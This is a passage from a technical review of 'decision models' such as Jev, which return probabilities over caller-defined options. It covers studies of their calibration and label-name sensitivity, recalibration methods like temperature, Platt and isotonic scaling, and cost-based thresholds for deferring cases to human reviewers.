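*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces decision models to earlier methods. Researchers had turned classification into predicting one of a few chosen words, and GPT-3 popularized comparing the probabilities of possible answers without training for the task. Some search systems rank documents by comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false". Researchers also knew that the wording of the labels and the order of the options could shift such probabilities. Decision models differ mainly in letting the caller declare new options with every request, ask many separate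 questions about one text, and have software act on the probabilities.

Training with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, instead of rewarding only correct answers can make those probabilities better calibrated. TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions but has not published the reward it uses.

### What the makers have published

Developers of some open models document how the models score the options. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) reports that a model called Nimble adds no layers to its language model. Nimble labels the options with letters and reads the language model's scores for those letters. It is trained to maximise the log probability of the right letter. Cloudflare's Clef adds a component with roughly 30 million parameters that gathers evidence for each option from the text and lets the questions in a request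 inform one another. Cloudflare has published that component but not its training data.

TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture, weights or training data, but says that Jev is "neither small nor an LLM". In *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, Hume (2026) inferred from 10,000 requests that Jev derives its probabilities from the internal representations of a pretrained language model. The two accounts might differ only on whether a language model that no longer generates text still counts as one, but outsiders can't confirm this.

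They can study Jev's replies, though, and Tang and Zheng collected the early papers' observations. The replies gave probabilities to only two decimal places, unlike the quick-start example, and in 2.4 million answers Jev never gave a probability below 0.01. For a rare category, such as one where one file in 1,000 is positive, Jev's average probability would therefore be at least ten times the true rate. In another test, up to 1.33% of decisions changed when researchers sent the same questions twice.

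Less is public about some competitors. Smith reports that Microsoft made Decision-1 by further training Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. OpenAI has said that its service uses Luna but has not documented how it obtains the probabilities, so the service may simply read the probabilities Luna assigns to the label tokens.

### What the format adds

Tang and Zheng audited 28 papers that appeared between 19 and 24 September, within nine days of Jev's release. They found that the clearest gains were in speed and cost. Jev charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, and TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Jevals' *What Is Jev?* (2026) includes a recorded example of Jev answering four questions about a support message in 0.45 seconds. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same four answers as text in 1.38 seconds, without probabilities.

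The papers did not show that returning typed probabilities makes a model more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. In one controlled comparison, a dedicated component for scoring options did not improve average accuracy when researchers kept the underlying model, training data and training budget the same. In another, they trained Qwen3-4B both ways. The typed version had an AUROC of 0.972, against 0.950 for the ordinary one, but the two were equally well calibrated after the same correction. The ordinary version's AUROC did not differ significantly from that of three typed versions combined.

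Some of the speed comes from reading a long text once and then answering many questions about it, rather than from the output format. The operator of an ordinary language model could do the same. When researchers requested all 17 labels of a contract from Jev instead of one, the median response time rose only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds.

Tang and Zheng also found that Jev was less accurate than stronger models on harder tasks. Several of the papers that reported equal accuracy used tests so easy that most systems scored near the maximum. The model's confidence was less informative when it had to judge an answer without a reference answer. Nearly all of this evidence came from one version of one commercial model, and Tang and Zheng call their review an early map.

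Later experiments support their main conclusion. Rastogi and Saravia trained five designs for scoring options on the same small language model, and all five had accuracies between 81.3% and 82.0%. Using a language model with 4 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion raised accuracy by 4 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and by 11 on new kinds.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compared systems built on the same base, using social media posts in five languages. OpenAI's decision service matched GPT-6 Luna in quality with a fifth of the median response time. A small decision model, Strands Decider 2B, scored ten points higher on a 100-point scale than a general model of the same size. Piccolo and colleagues attribute that gain to the decision model's training, because the general model still scored lower when they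 read its label probabilities directly.

An office choosing between the two kinds of model should therefore compare specific models. If it handles only a few hundred files a month, an extra second per file hardly matters. The savings matter more for work on the scale of *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which made 346,009 requests for less than $10.

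### Why studies of Jev's calibration disagree

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 datasets and found its probabilities for choice questions well calibrated. Its accuracy was 95% to 99% on four well-known tests, including one of film reviews. It did much worse when it had to choose a sequence of actions, completing, for example, 35% of unseen household tasks in a simulated home and 42% of 90 text adventure games. This weakness matters for an office that chains many decisions together, but not for text classification.

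A month later, *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) described Jev as "systematically underconfident". The researchers wrote explicit rules and used a program to generate cases whose right answers followed from them. In one task, the priority of a support ticket depended on the urgency of the request, whether the customer was angry, and the customer's service tier. Jev was the most accurate decision model on this task, but its accuracy varied by 24 percentage points depending on how the same rule was worded.

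Both studies tested version 1.13.0, so an update doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Deußer and colleagues used public datasets, some of which may have been in Jev's training data, while Sharma and colleagues generated new cases. Jev's probabilities could be reliable for familiar questions but wrong for questions about a new rule supplied in the prompt.

The studies also used different standards. Sharma and colleagues compared each expected calibration error (ECE) with the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on a sample of the same size. For example, a model with an ECE of 0.03 on 10,000 answers would be calibrated well enough for most offices, but its error would be about three times the 0.01 that chance alone would produce with ten equally filled bins.

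Calibration can also change with the wording of the prompt. Deußer and colleagues used one fixed prompt template per dataset, so they didn't test this. If a new wording lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points and average confidence by only 5, a calibrated model becomes overconfident by 15 points. How much wording matters depends on the task. In the emotion study, the scores of the best systems, including Jev, had a standard deviation of only about one point across prompts.

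TypeSafe's documentation advises against questions that weigh several factors, like the one about ticket priority. It tells users to split them into simpler questions and combine the answers in their own code. Jev was nearly perfect on some simpler questions about the same tickets, such as whether the customer was angry. But splitting the priority question would not have removed all of Jev's errors, because it applied the parts about anger and service tier correctly and mainly overestimated how urgent some requests were.

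Underconfidence can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a ticket has a 90% chance of being medium priority and a 10% chance of being high, and that ranking a ticket too low is twice as bad as ranking it too high. Choosing "medium" has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and choosing "high" has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If an underconfident model gives the two levels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected losses become 0.8 for "medium" and 0.6 for "high", so the software chooses "high". Sharma and colleagues found that when some errors were worse than others, following Jev's probabilities could be worse than taking its top answer.

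Jev could also be overconfident. When Sharma and colleagues deleted the line giving the customer's service tier, two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well, yet Jev gave its top level an average probability of 0.89. On the main questions, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones at least as well as any other tested model's did, so the office could still use that confidence to decide which labels to recheck first.

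Better calibration doesn't necessarily make a model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On medical exam questions, Madrid-García found that Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, with an expected calibration error of 0.063 against 0.146. Jev gave 52.9% of its answers a probability of at least 0.9, and 93.4% of those were right. But when Madrid-García selected a similar share of GPT-6 Sol's answers, taking the most confident ones, they were just as accurate. On difficult diagnostic cases, Jev's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than GPT-6 Sol's, with an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.768.

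Results may differ for newer versions and other languages. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.5% for Jev 1.14, the lowest among the models it compares. *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) compared decision models in 122 languages and found that English results poorly predicted results in the others. On one reading test, Decision-1 was best in English but far behind Jev in Burmese.

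### What a valid option does not guarantee

Jev can return only options the caller listed, because it gives any other answer a probability of zero. Almeida's claim that Jev "can't hallucinate" is true in this narrow sense. The guarantee saves programmers work, since their software never has to handle an unexpected reply. It doesn't make the chosen option correct, and Sun and colleagues showed that a model's choice may not even be based on what the caller intended.

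Each option has a short name, such as "yes", and a definition, such as "A human should inspect this run." Sun and colleagues took 1,200 yes/no questions about invoices, security alerts, customer service and records of AI agents' work. They swapped the definitions of the two names and left everything else unchanged. A model that follows the definitions would now return the other name. They counted how often each model instead switched to a different definition, and repeated the test with other pairs of names. They ran it on Jev and two open models, one of which, Open-Jev, is unrelated to TypeSafe and answered 1,800 questions:

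| Option names | Jev | Laya | Open-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes / no | 32.5% | 76.9% | 19.5% |
| true / false | 31.9% | 49.7% | 47.8% |
| present / absent | 15.2% | 47.8% | 24.1% |
| 0 / 1 | 2.1% | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| A / B | 1.7% | 6.0% | 26.0% |

Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the average of Jev's sensitivity and specificity from 71.3% to 51.6%, about as good as guessing. It lowered Laya's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.23, meaning that Laya mostly ranked the cases in the wrong order, which changing the threshold could not fix.

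The everyday meaning of a label's name often conflicts with the label's definition. In the child welfare study, "Present" covered past use, treatment and mere concerns. A decision model that follows the everyday meaning of "present" might mark opioids as absent for a man two years sober, although the office's definition counts them as present.

Sun and colleagues suggest giving the options neutral names and putting all the meaning in their definitions. On yes/no questions, naming the options 0 and 1 or using random strings made Jev's decisions far more stable with no loss of accuracy. This doesn't work for every model. Open-Jev still changed 26% of its decisions when the options were named A and B. On questions with three or more options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%.

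A decision model also gives the official no explanation for the number it returns. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, gives the example of a message that Jev marks as spam without showing what in it caused the decision. The language model in the child welfare study had to quote the words that supported each label. Written explanations from ordinary models can be wrong, but an official can check a quotation against the file.

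When an office asks several questions about one file, the answers can also contradict each other. If the probability that a father uses opioids is 0.7, the probability that he doesn't must be 0.3. Softmax makes probabilities add up to 1 only across the options within one question, and Jev evaluates each question separately. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether such answers were consistent, using 160 items with three possible labels each, exactly one of which could apply.

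Jev was asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated requests would explain. In 32 of 480 pairs, both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5, so software with a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted both a statement and its opposite, or rejected both. Jev also tended to give individual labels too high a probability. The probabilities it gave separately for an item's three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

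Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, had larger errors than Jev. Its average miss was 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the probability of the first token, and 0.122 when they prompted it to write out its probabilities. But Jev's smaller errors matter more if users follow TypeSafe's advice to ask many small questions and combine the answers. A calibration test that uses only one form of each question would not reveal these errors.

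Putting mutually exclusive labels into one choice question makes their probabilities sum to 1 but doesn't ensure that the probabilities are right. Li and colleagues found that Jev's probability for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between a choice question and a yes/no question. Tang and Zheng describe a study simulating a population's answers, in which probabilities from separate yes/no questions, rescaled to sum to 1, were much better calibrated than those from a single choice question. An office can find out which form suits its files by trying both on cases whose answers it already knows.

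## Correcting the probabilities with labelled cases

If labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, an office can replace the 0.9 with 0.7. Recalibration does this for every confidence number a classifier gives. It leaves the model unchanged and needs only the confidence numbers and a sample of cases with known answers, so it works even with a commercial model that the office can't retrain.

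The office draws a random sample of the files the classifier will handle, runs the classifier on them with the same prompt it will use in practice, and has experts label them without seeing the classifier's answers. It then fits a correction on one part of the sample and tests it on the rest, for example by comparing Brier scores before and after the correction. If labels are scarce, the office can split the sample into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. Once the correction has passed this test, the office can refit it on all the labelled files.

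For a yes/no question, the office should correct the probability of "yes" rather than the model's confidence in its chosen label. In the office with 10,000 files, 27% of the flagged files were labelled correctly, compared with 99.8% of the unflagged ones. A correction based on confidence alone would treat a flagged file and an unflagged file the same way whenever their labels had the same confidence.

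### Temperature scaling

Two common corrections work on log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.94 for 0.95. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature *T*:

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) / *T*

With *T* = 2, the log-odds of 0.95 fall from 2.94 to 1.47, so the corrected probability is about 0.81. With more than two options, the method divides each option's score *z*ᵢ by *T* before applying softmax:

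*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The office chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on its labelled files. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 3, but Ma and colleagues needed temperatures up to 4.48 for the answer tokens of open models solving mathematics problems.

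In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that this single-number correction cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories. More flexible corrections did no better on most of their image tests.

Temperature scaling never changes which option has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. For a yes/no classifier it also keeps the cases in the same order, which leaves discrimination unchanged. With three or more options, the order of the cases can change. Suppose the model gives one file probabilities of 0.63, 0.185 and 0.185, and another 0.51, 0.49 and almost 0. At a temperature of 2, the first file's top probability falls to 0.48 and the second's to 0.50.

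Temperature scaling can't correct a tendency to say "yes" too often, because a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. It also can't lower a stated confidence of 100%, because the log-odds are infinite. An office that gets such values has to cap them first, for instance at 99%.

### Platt scaling

Platt scaling adds a second number, *b*, which shifts every case toward "yes" or "no":

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = *a* × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *b*

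When *b* = 0, this is temperature scaling with *T* = 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.62 and 0.5 becomes 0.27.

Language models not trained on the task often need this shift. *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks* (Estienne, Vera and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature scaling alone often did little for these models, and that adding a shift for each category helped a lot. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also found temperature scaling generally ineffective. Guo and colleagues probably had better results because their networks had been trained on labelled examples of the same task, and so had already learned how common each category was.

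Platt scaling can only multiply the log-odds by a constant *a* and add a constant *b*. If a classifier is calibrated up to 0.9 and overconfident above it, no choice of *a* and *b* will correct the probabilities above 0.9 without miscalibrating the lower ones.

### Isotonic regression and the injury records

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher original probability should never get a lower corrected one. Among all functions *f* that obey this rule, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled cases:

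minimise Σ (*f*(*p*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer for case *i* was "yes". When the office is correcting confidence in a label, *y*ᵢ is instead 1 if the label was right. The solution is a step function. The program sorts the cases by probability, and wherever a group has a lower share of 1s than the group below it, the program merges the two and assigns the merged group its overall share of 1s.

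In *How Confident are AI Classifiers About Their Own Confidence?*, Circo (2026) tried this on 500 short notes about injuries from a US surveillance system. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano had to choose which of 26 codes described the injured body part, and it was right 86% of the time. The last column below applies the merging rule to Circo's groups:

| Average token probability | Records | Share right | After merging |
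|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.57 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 0.65 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 15 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 0.87 | 24 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 434 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Circo fitted the step function to the individual records instead of these groups, which corrected a token probability of 0.85 to 0.61. The unrounded value equals 35/57, so that step apparently covered 57 records, 35 of them classified correctly. The 0.61 is a rough estimate, because a sample of 57 gives a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.73.

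Circo also fitted the correction and measured its result on the same 500 records, and notes that a production system should validate it on separate records. Isotonic regression always appears perfectly calibrated on the cases used to fit it, because each corrected probability equals the share of correct classifications among the cases given that probability.

The model's stated confidence needed less correction than the token probability. Circo's tables imply an ECE of about 0.04 for the stated confidence and 0.09 for the token probability. However, the model correctly classified all seven records with a stated confidence of around 0.45, but only 64% of the 50 records between 0.7 and 0.8. Isotonic regression can't reproduce this pattern because it never gives a lower confidence a higher corrected value. With only seven records in the lower group, the pattern may be due to chance.

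### How many labels a correction needs

The documentation for the software library scikit-learn (*Calibration of predicted probabilities*) advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 labelled cases, because the fitted step function then fits noise in the sample. Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that 50 labelled mathematics problems were enough to reduce the calibration error substantially. Their models started out so overconfident that even a crude correction helped.

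The number of errors in the sample matters more than its size. Ma and colleagues found that accurate models needed more labels, because a small random sample of such a model's answers contains few mistakes. If a classifier is right on 95% of files, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no errors. The temperature with the lowest log loss would then be as close to zero as the software allows, and the classifier would assign a probability of nearly 100% to its answer on every file.

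An office can find more of the classifier's errors for the same effort by labelling extra files that the classifier flagged or was unsure about. Selecting files by the classifier's probability doesn't change the share of positives at each probability, so it doesn't bias an estimate of that share. The estimate is biased if the office selects files by their true answer, for example by adding files of parents it already knows to be using opioids.

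In the largest comparison of corrections, smooth curves did better than step functions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, tested dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. For yes/no questions, the three best on average were Platt scaling and two closely related methods. Isotonic regression did worse on the Brier score because each step gives the same probability to cases that originally had different ones, which loses some of the original ranking. ECE doesn't measure that loss, which may partly explain why isotonic regression beat temperature scaling on ECE in 29 of Ma and colleagues' 30 comparisons on answer tokens.

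The comparison included no language models, so its ranking of methods may not carry over exactly. For the older kinds of model for tabular data, no correction was reliably better than leaving the probabilities alone, and several made them worse. One of these was Platt scaling applied to the probabilities instead of their log-odds, which is an easy mistake to make. An office should therefore keep a correction only if it improves the Brier score on the files held back for testing.

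### What no correction of this kind can fix

All three methods use only the model's probability, so they can't separate two files with the same probability. Berta and colleagues point out that no such correction can improve how well a classifier discriminates. If a model gives a confidence of exactly 95% to half the files, as Qwen3-32B did with film reviews, those files will still share one probability after correction. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that isotonic regression becomes a lookup table when there are so few distinct values.

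The same limit applies to groups of people. If a confidence of 0.8 is right on average but too high for files translated from Spanish, a single correction will leave it at about 0.8, still too high for those files. To fix this, the office would have to fit a separate correction for the translated files, or at least a separate *b*.

Errors in the reference labels carry over into the correction. Suppose the model is right on 99% of the files to which it assigns a probability of 0.99, but the expert who labels them is wrong at random on 5%. The model will agree with the expert on only about 94% of these files, so the correction will wrongly lower the 0.99 to 0.94.

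### When positives are rarer than in the test

Developers often test classifiers on collections in which half the cases are positive, while in the office only 2% may be. If the developer's probabilities were calibrated on the test collection, the office can correct them without labelling files one by one. It needs only the two prevalences, π for the test collection and π′ for the office. By Bayes' rule:

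*q*/(1 − *q*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

A probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. In the test collection the prevalence odds are 1, and in the office they are 0.02/0.98 = 0.0204. The corrected odds are 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184, and the corrected probability is 0.184/1.184, or about 0.16, so the file is probably negative. A file would need an original probability of 0.98 to have even odds of being positive in this office.

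The correction subtracts 3.89 from every case's log-odds. It is Platt scaling with *a* = 1 and a *b* that comes from the prevalences instead of labelled files. Estienne and colleagues likewise explain the shift in their own corrections as compensating for a mismatch between the category frequencies the model implies and those of the task. In earlier work, they successfully set the shift from known frequencies alone.

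The corrected probability depends heavily on the office's estimate of the share of its files that are positive. The same 0.90 becomes 0.08 if the estimate is 1% and 0.27 if it is 4%.

The formula also assumes that only the mix of positives and negatives has changed, so positive files must resemble the positives in the test collection, and negative files its negatives. This assumption often fails when someone has preselected the test cases. The harmless posts that Bluesky's moderation system picked out presumably looked suspicious, whereas most harmless posts on the network don't. A classifier would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary posts, so the formula would push its probabilities too low. An office can check for this by labelling a few dozen of its own files that the classifier gave high probabilities.

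### Fine-tuning first, then recalibrating

An office with labelled files and an open model could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on those files. Estienne and colleagues compared fine-tuning with recalibration and also combined the two. They used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion on five tasks, from judging film reviews to sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types. The number of labelled examples ranged from 32 to 2,464.

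The baseline for log loss was a program that ignores the text and always returns the overall frequency of each category. Before any adaptation, Llama's probabilities were worse than that program's on four of the five tasks, although its labels were better than always choosing the most common category. Fine-tuning greatly improved both the probabilities and the labels, but left the model overconfident.

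Fitting a temperature on the examples used for fine-tuning doesn't help, because the model is already well calibrated on those. Setting some examples aside for the temperature leaves fewer for training. Estienne and colleagues get around this as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the other 30% and fit a temperature to the results.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, this time on all the examples.
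4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the model from step 3.

This assumes that the two fine-tuned models are overconfident to a similar degree, which seems to have held well enough. Combining fine-tuning with recalibration did at least as well as either alone on log loss and errors, for both models and at all sample sizes. After fine-tuning, temperature scaling worked better than corrections that include a shift, presumably because the model had already learned the category frequencies from the examples.

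Recalibration alone is still reasonable when few labelled examples are available. Llama's log loss was about as good with recalibration as with fine-tuning when there were 80 examples for 20 categories of newsgroup posts, or 154 examples for 77 types of bank question. Both models are small by current standards, and Estienne and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where the prompt and the kind of text stay the same.

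### A correction that carries over to new tasks

*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces CalibFormer, a method meant to avoid fitting a new correction for every task. It is for prompts that contain some labelled examples. As the language model reads each example, it assigns probabilities to the possible labels before it reaches the right one. A small separate network compares those probabilities with the right labels and estimates how likely the model is to be right about the new case.

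Dhar and colleagues trained this network once, on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and up to eight new tasks. These are the average calibration errors in percent, with examples chosen at random. The middle column shows the better of two ways of fitting a temperature to the examples in the prompt:

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
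| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

When the prompt contained examples similar to the new case, Phi-4-mini's error fell from 18.3% to 6.1%.

The correction carries over, but it still needs labelled examples from the new task, five to eight in the Gemini test. Temperature scaling on the same examples achieved between half and nine tenths of the improvement, so much of the benefit comes from using the prompt's examples as a small calibration sample. Some results were also poor despite the averages. On a test of when to call a software tool, Phi-4-mini's error was still 13.1% after correction. Qwen3.5-9B was already well calibrated at recognising counterfactual statements in product reviews, and CalibFormer raised its error from 4.9% to 5.4%. Dhar and colleagues offer no guarantee for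 a new task, so an office with a few hundred labelled files of its own should still use them to check the result.

### Why a correction expires

A correction is specific to one model, one prompt and one mix of cases. To test the effect of changing the prompt, Kim and Kang fitted corrections to the token probabilities of a set of answers under one prompt, then applied them to the same answers under another. In all 20 combinations of model and question set, this gave a worse Brier score than a correction fitted under the matching prompt. With isotonic regression, the mismatched corrections scored about 0.32 on average, whichever prompt they were fitted under, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for matching corrections. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

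The two prompts were very different, since one contained only the question. A light rewording may do no harm. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) found that a cutoff for accepting answers still worked after a change to formal wording but failed when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

Changing the model can do as much damage. Ma and colleagues fitted an isotonic correction to Qwen3 4B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems. Llama's ECE worsened from 0.17 to 0.62, though a correction fitted to Llama did Qwen no harm. Two versions of the same model are probably more alike than Qwen and Llama, but an office can't assume that an update is an improvement. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the newest of three successive Llama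 releases matched human survey results worst, though on only 14 comparisons.

A correction can stop fitting when the mix of cases changes, even if the model and prompt stay the same. If only the prevalence has changed, the formula based on Bayes' rule can adjust the correction, but it can't adjust for a change in difficulty. When Ma and colleagues applied a correction fitted to Llama's answers on hard problems to easier ones, the ECE rose by about 0.2, because the correction lowered confidence that was mostly justified.

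When the model or prompt changes, the office can run the new version on the files it has already labelled and refit the correction within hours, because the reference labels don't depend on the model or prompt. It should therefore keep those files and record which model version and prompt each correction belongs to. The office does need new labels for new kinds of cases, but it may not notice when such cases start to arrive.

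The flagged files can show when the correction is out of date, because officials investigate many of them anyway and learn whether the flag was right. If the corrected probabilities of 100 recently investigated flags average 0.27, about 27 should turn out to be right, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 18. If only 12 are right, the correction is probably out of date. This count would not reveal a rise in missed cases, so the office also needs to label a few unflagged files from time to time.

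## Choosing which cases to accept and which to send to a person

An official needs more than a well-calibrated probability to decide what to do. Whether a 27% chance of opioid misuse justifies an investigation depends on how bad a needless investigation is compared with a missed case.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed case. If a file has a probability *p* of being positive, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving it unflagged has an expected cost of *pM*. Flagging is cheaper when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

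*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. Only this ratio matters, so the office doesn't have to put a monetary value on a child's safety. The office must accept, however, that with this ratio about nine in ten files with a probability just above 0.10 will be false alarms.

The formula needs probabilities that are calibrated near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the classifier gives 1,000 files a probability of 0.06, but 150 of them are positive. The office flags none of them, and the 150 misses do as much harm as 1,350 false alarms. Flagging all 1,000 files would have caused only 850 false alarms. If the classifier had given these files 0.11, its probabilities would still have been too low, but the office would have flagged the files, as it would have with accurate probabilities. An office should therefore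 check calibration separately for files with probabilities near its threshold.

When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold can fall below every probability the classifier returns. If a miss is 199 times as bad, for example, the threshold is 0.005. Rafe and Das (2026) found in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* that Jev never returned a probability below 0.01, so without recalibration it would flag every file at that threshold.

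### Deferral and coverage

The office can also set the label aside and have a person read the file. This is deferral, and coverage is the share of files that the classifier decides without it. Let *R* be the cost of a review and *W* the cost of acting on a wrong label. Accepting a label that has a probability *c* of being right has an expected cost of (1 − *c*)*W*. If reviewers never made mistakes, the office should accept the label when:

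*c* > 1 − *R*/*W*

If a wrong action costs as much as ten reviews, the threshold for accepting a classification without review is a 0.90 probability that it is correct. If reviewers would get a share *e* of the files wrong, the threshold falls to 1 − *R*/*W* − *e*, where *R* is the cost of a review and *W* is the cost of a wrong action. When *e* is 5%, the threshold is 0.85.

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the effect of poor calibration at this kind of threshold. They gave Jev and the open model Laya 2,000 requests to a voice assistant and asked which of five purposes each request had. When they counted a wrong action as equal to ten reviews, the average loss in Portuguese was equivalent to 0.25 reviews per request with Jev and 0.99 with Laya, compared with 1 for sending every request to a person. Temperature scaling lowered Laya's loss to 0.79. When they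 counted a wrong action as equal to 100 reviews, Laya's loss was 3.04 without temperature scaling and 1.28 with it, so sending every request to a person would have been better in both cases.

Deferring more cases removes more errors, but each further error takes more reviews to remove. On 1,000 Portuguese requests, Jev made 53 errors. Deferring the 100 requests it was least confident about would have removed 32 of them, at about three reviews per error. The next 100 would have taken about six reviews per error, and deferring more after that would have removed almost no further errors. Four errors were among the 728 answers to which Jev gave a probability of 1.00, so no threshold could separate them from the correct answers with the same probability.

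When a model is less accurate, very few of its judgements may be safe to accept without a person checking them. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open models judge whether students' science answers satisfied a point in a marking scheme. The four largest were right about 74% to 78% of the time. If a school had ranked their judgements by stated confidence, it could have accepted only 4% to 31% of them while keeping errors at or below 10%, depending on the set of questions. If it had ranked them by agreement among five samples instead, it could have accepted less than 1%, because all five samples usually agreed.

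Across models, 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, so a teacher who set the threshold at 0.8 because it sounds cautious would have sent few cases to a person. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend basing the threshold on the scores a model gives.

### Deferred cases are the hard ones

The accuracy of the whole arrangement depends on the people as well as the classifier:

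overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy on accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × reviewers' accuracy on deferred cases

Suppose the classifier classifies 80% of the files, with 97% accuracy, and sends the rest to reviewers. If the reviewers are right on 95% of theirs, overall accuracy is 96.6%. But they may reach 95% only on ordinary files, and the deferred files have vague notes and contradictory reports. If they are right on only 75% of these, overall accuracy falls to 92.6%. The office can estimate the reviewers' accuracy on deferred files by checking some of them against better evidence, such as a clinic's records. If a file lacks the necessary fact, the reviewer needs time to phone the clinic, because a second reading won't supply it.

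Some evidence suggests that people can do well on such cases. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2025) gave 20 biomedical researchers the 30 judgements about spinal scan reports that their model had made with the least confidence. Participants first answered on their own. When they disagreed with the model, they saw its probability and its main reason for and against the diagnosis, and could change their answer. With this help they were more accurate on average than they had been alone, and more accurate than the model. None of them specialised in spinal disorders, so the result doesn't show how much a specialist would gain. A section below discusses how reviewers respond to a displayed confidence.

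Cases can also go to another program. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, August 2026) tested this on 955 lung nodules, small growths that show up on chest scans and are sometimes cancer. A language model read a one-sentence description of each nodule and stated the probability that it was malignant. Platt scaling then corrected that probability. If the result was between 0.22 and 0.78, the case went to a specialist model trained on the scans themselves.

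The language model kept 76.5% of the cases. The combined system was right on 86.9% of all nodules, compared with 85.1% for the specialist model alone and 83.0% for the best of five language models alone. These figures imply that on the cases it kept, the language model was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the specialist model would have been. The combined system's gain over the specialist model was only about 17 nodules, so it could partly be chance. Recalibration mainly increased the share of cases the language model kept. With uncorrected confidences and the same cutoffs, it would have kept 65.5%, and the overall results would have been slightly worse.

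The test leaves out the cases for which deferral matters most. The reference labels were radiologists' ratings of how malignant each nodule looked, and Islam and colleagues excluded nodules with a median rating of 3 out of 5 as too ambiguous. The system also saves less work than its coverage suggests, because the descriptions came from radiologists' ratings of eight features, such as how sharp the nodule's edge was. A radiologist therefore had to examine every nodule before the language model could classify it.

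### Rare events and the review of flags

An accuracy target can make human review look unnecessary when positives are rare. Rafe and Das ran into this problem with police reports of road crashes in Texas. Officers write a short account of each crash, often including details that the form has no box for. Jev answered 27 questions about each of 195,857 accounts, for about $30 in total. For nine factors, such as fatigue or phone use, the researchers could check its answers against the form's coded fields. Jev met the target of an error rate below 5% on all nine without human review. But each factor was present in fewer than 5% of crashes, so a program that always answered "no" would have met it too.

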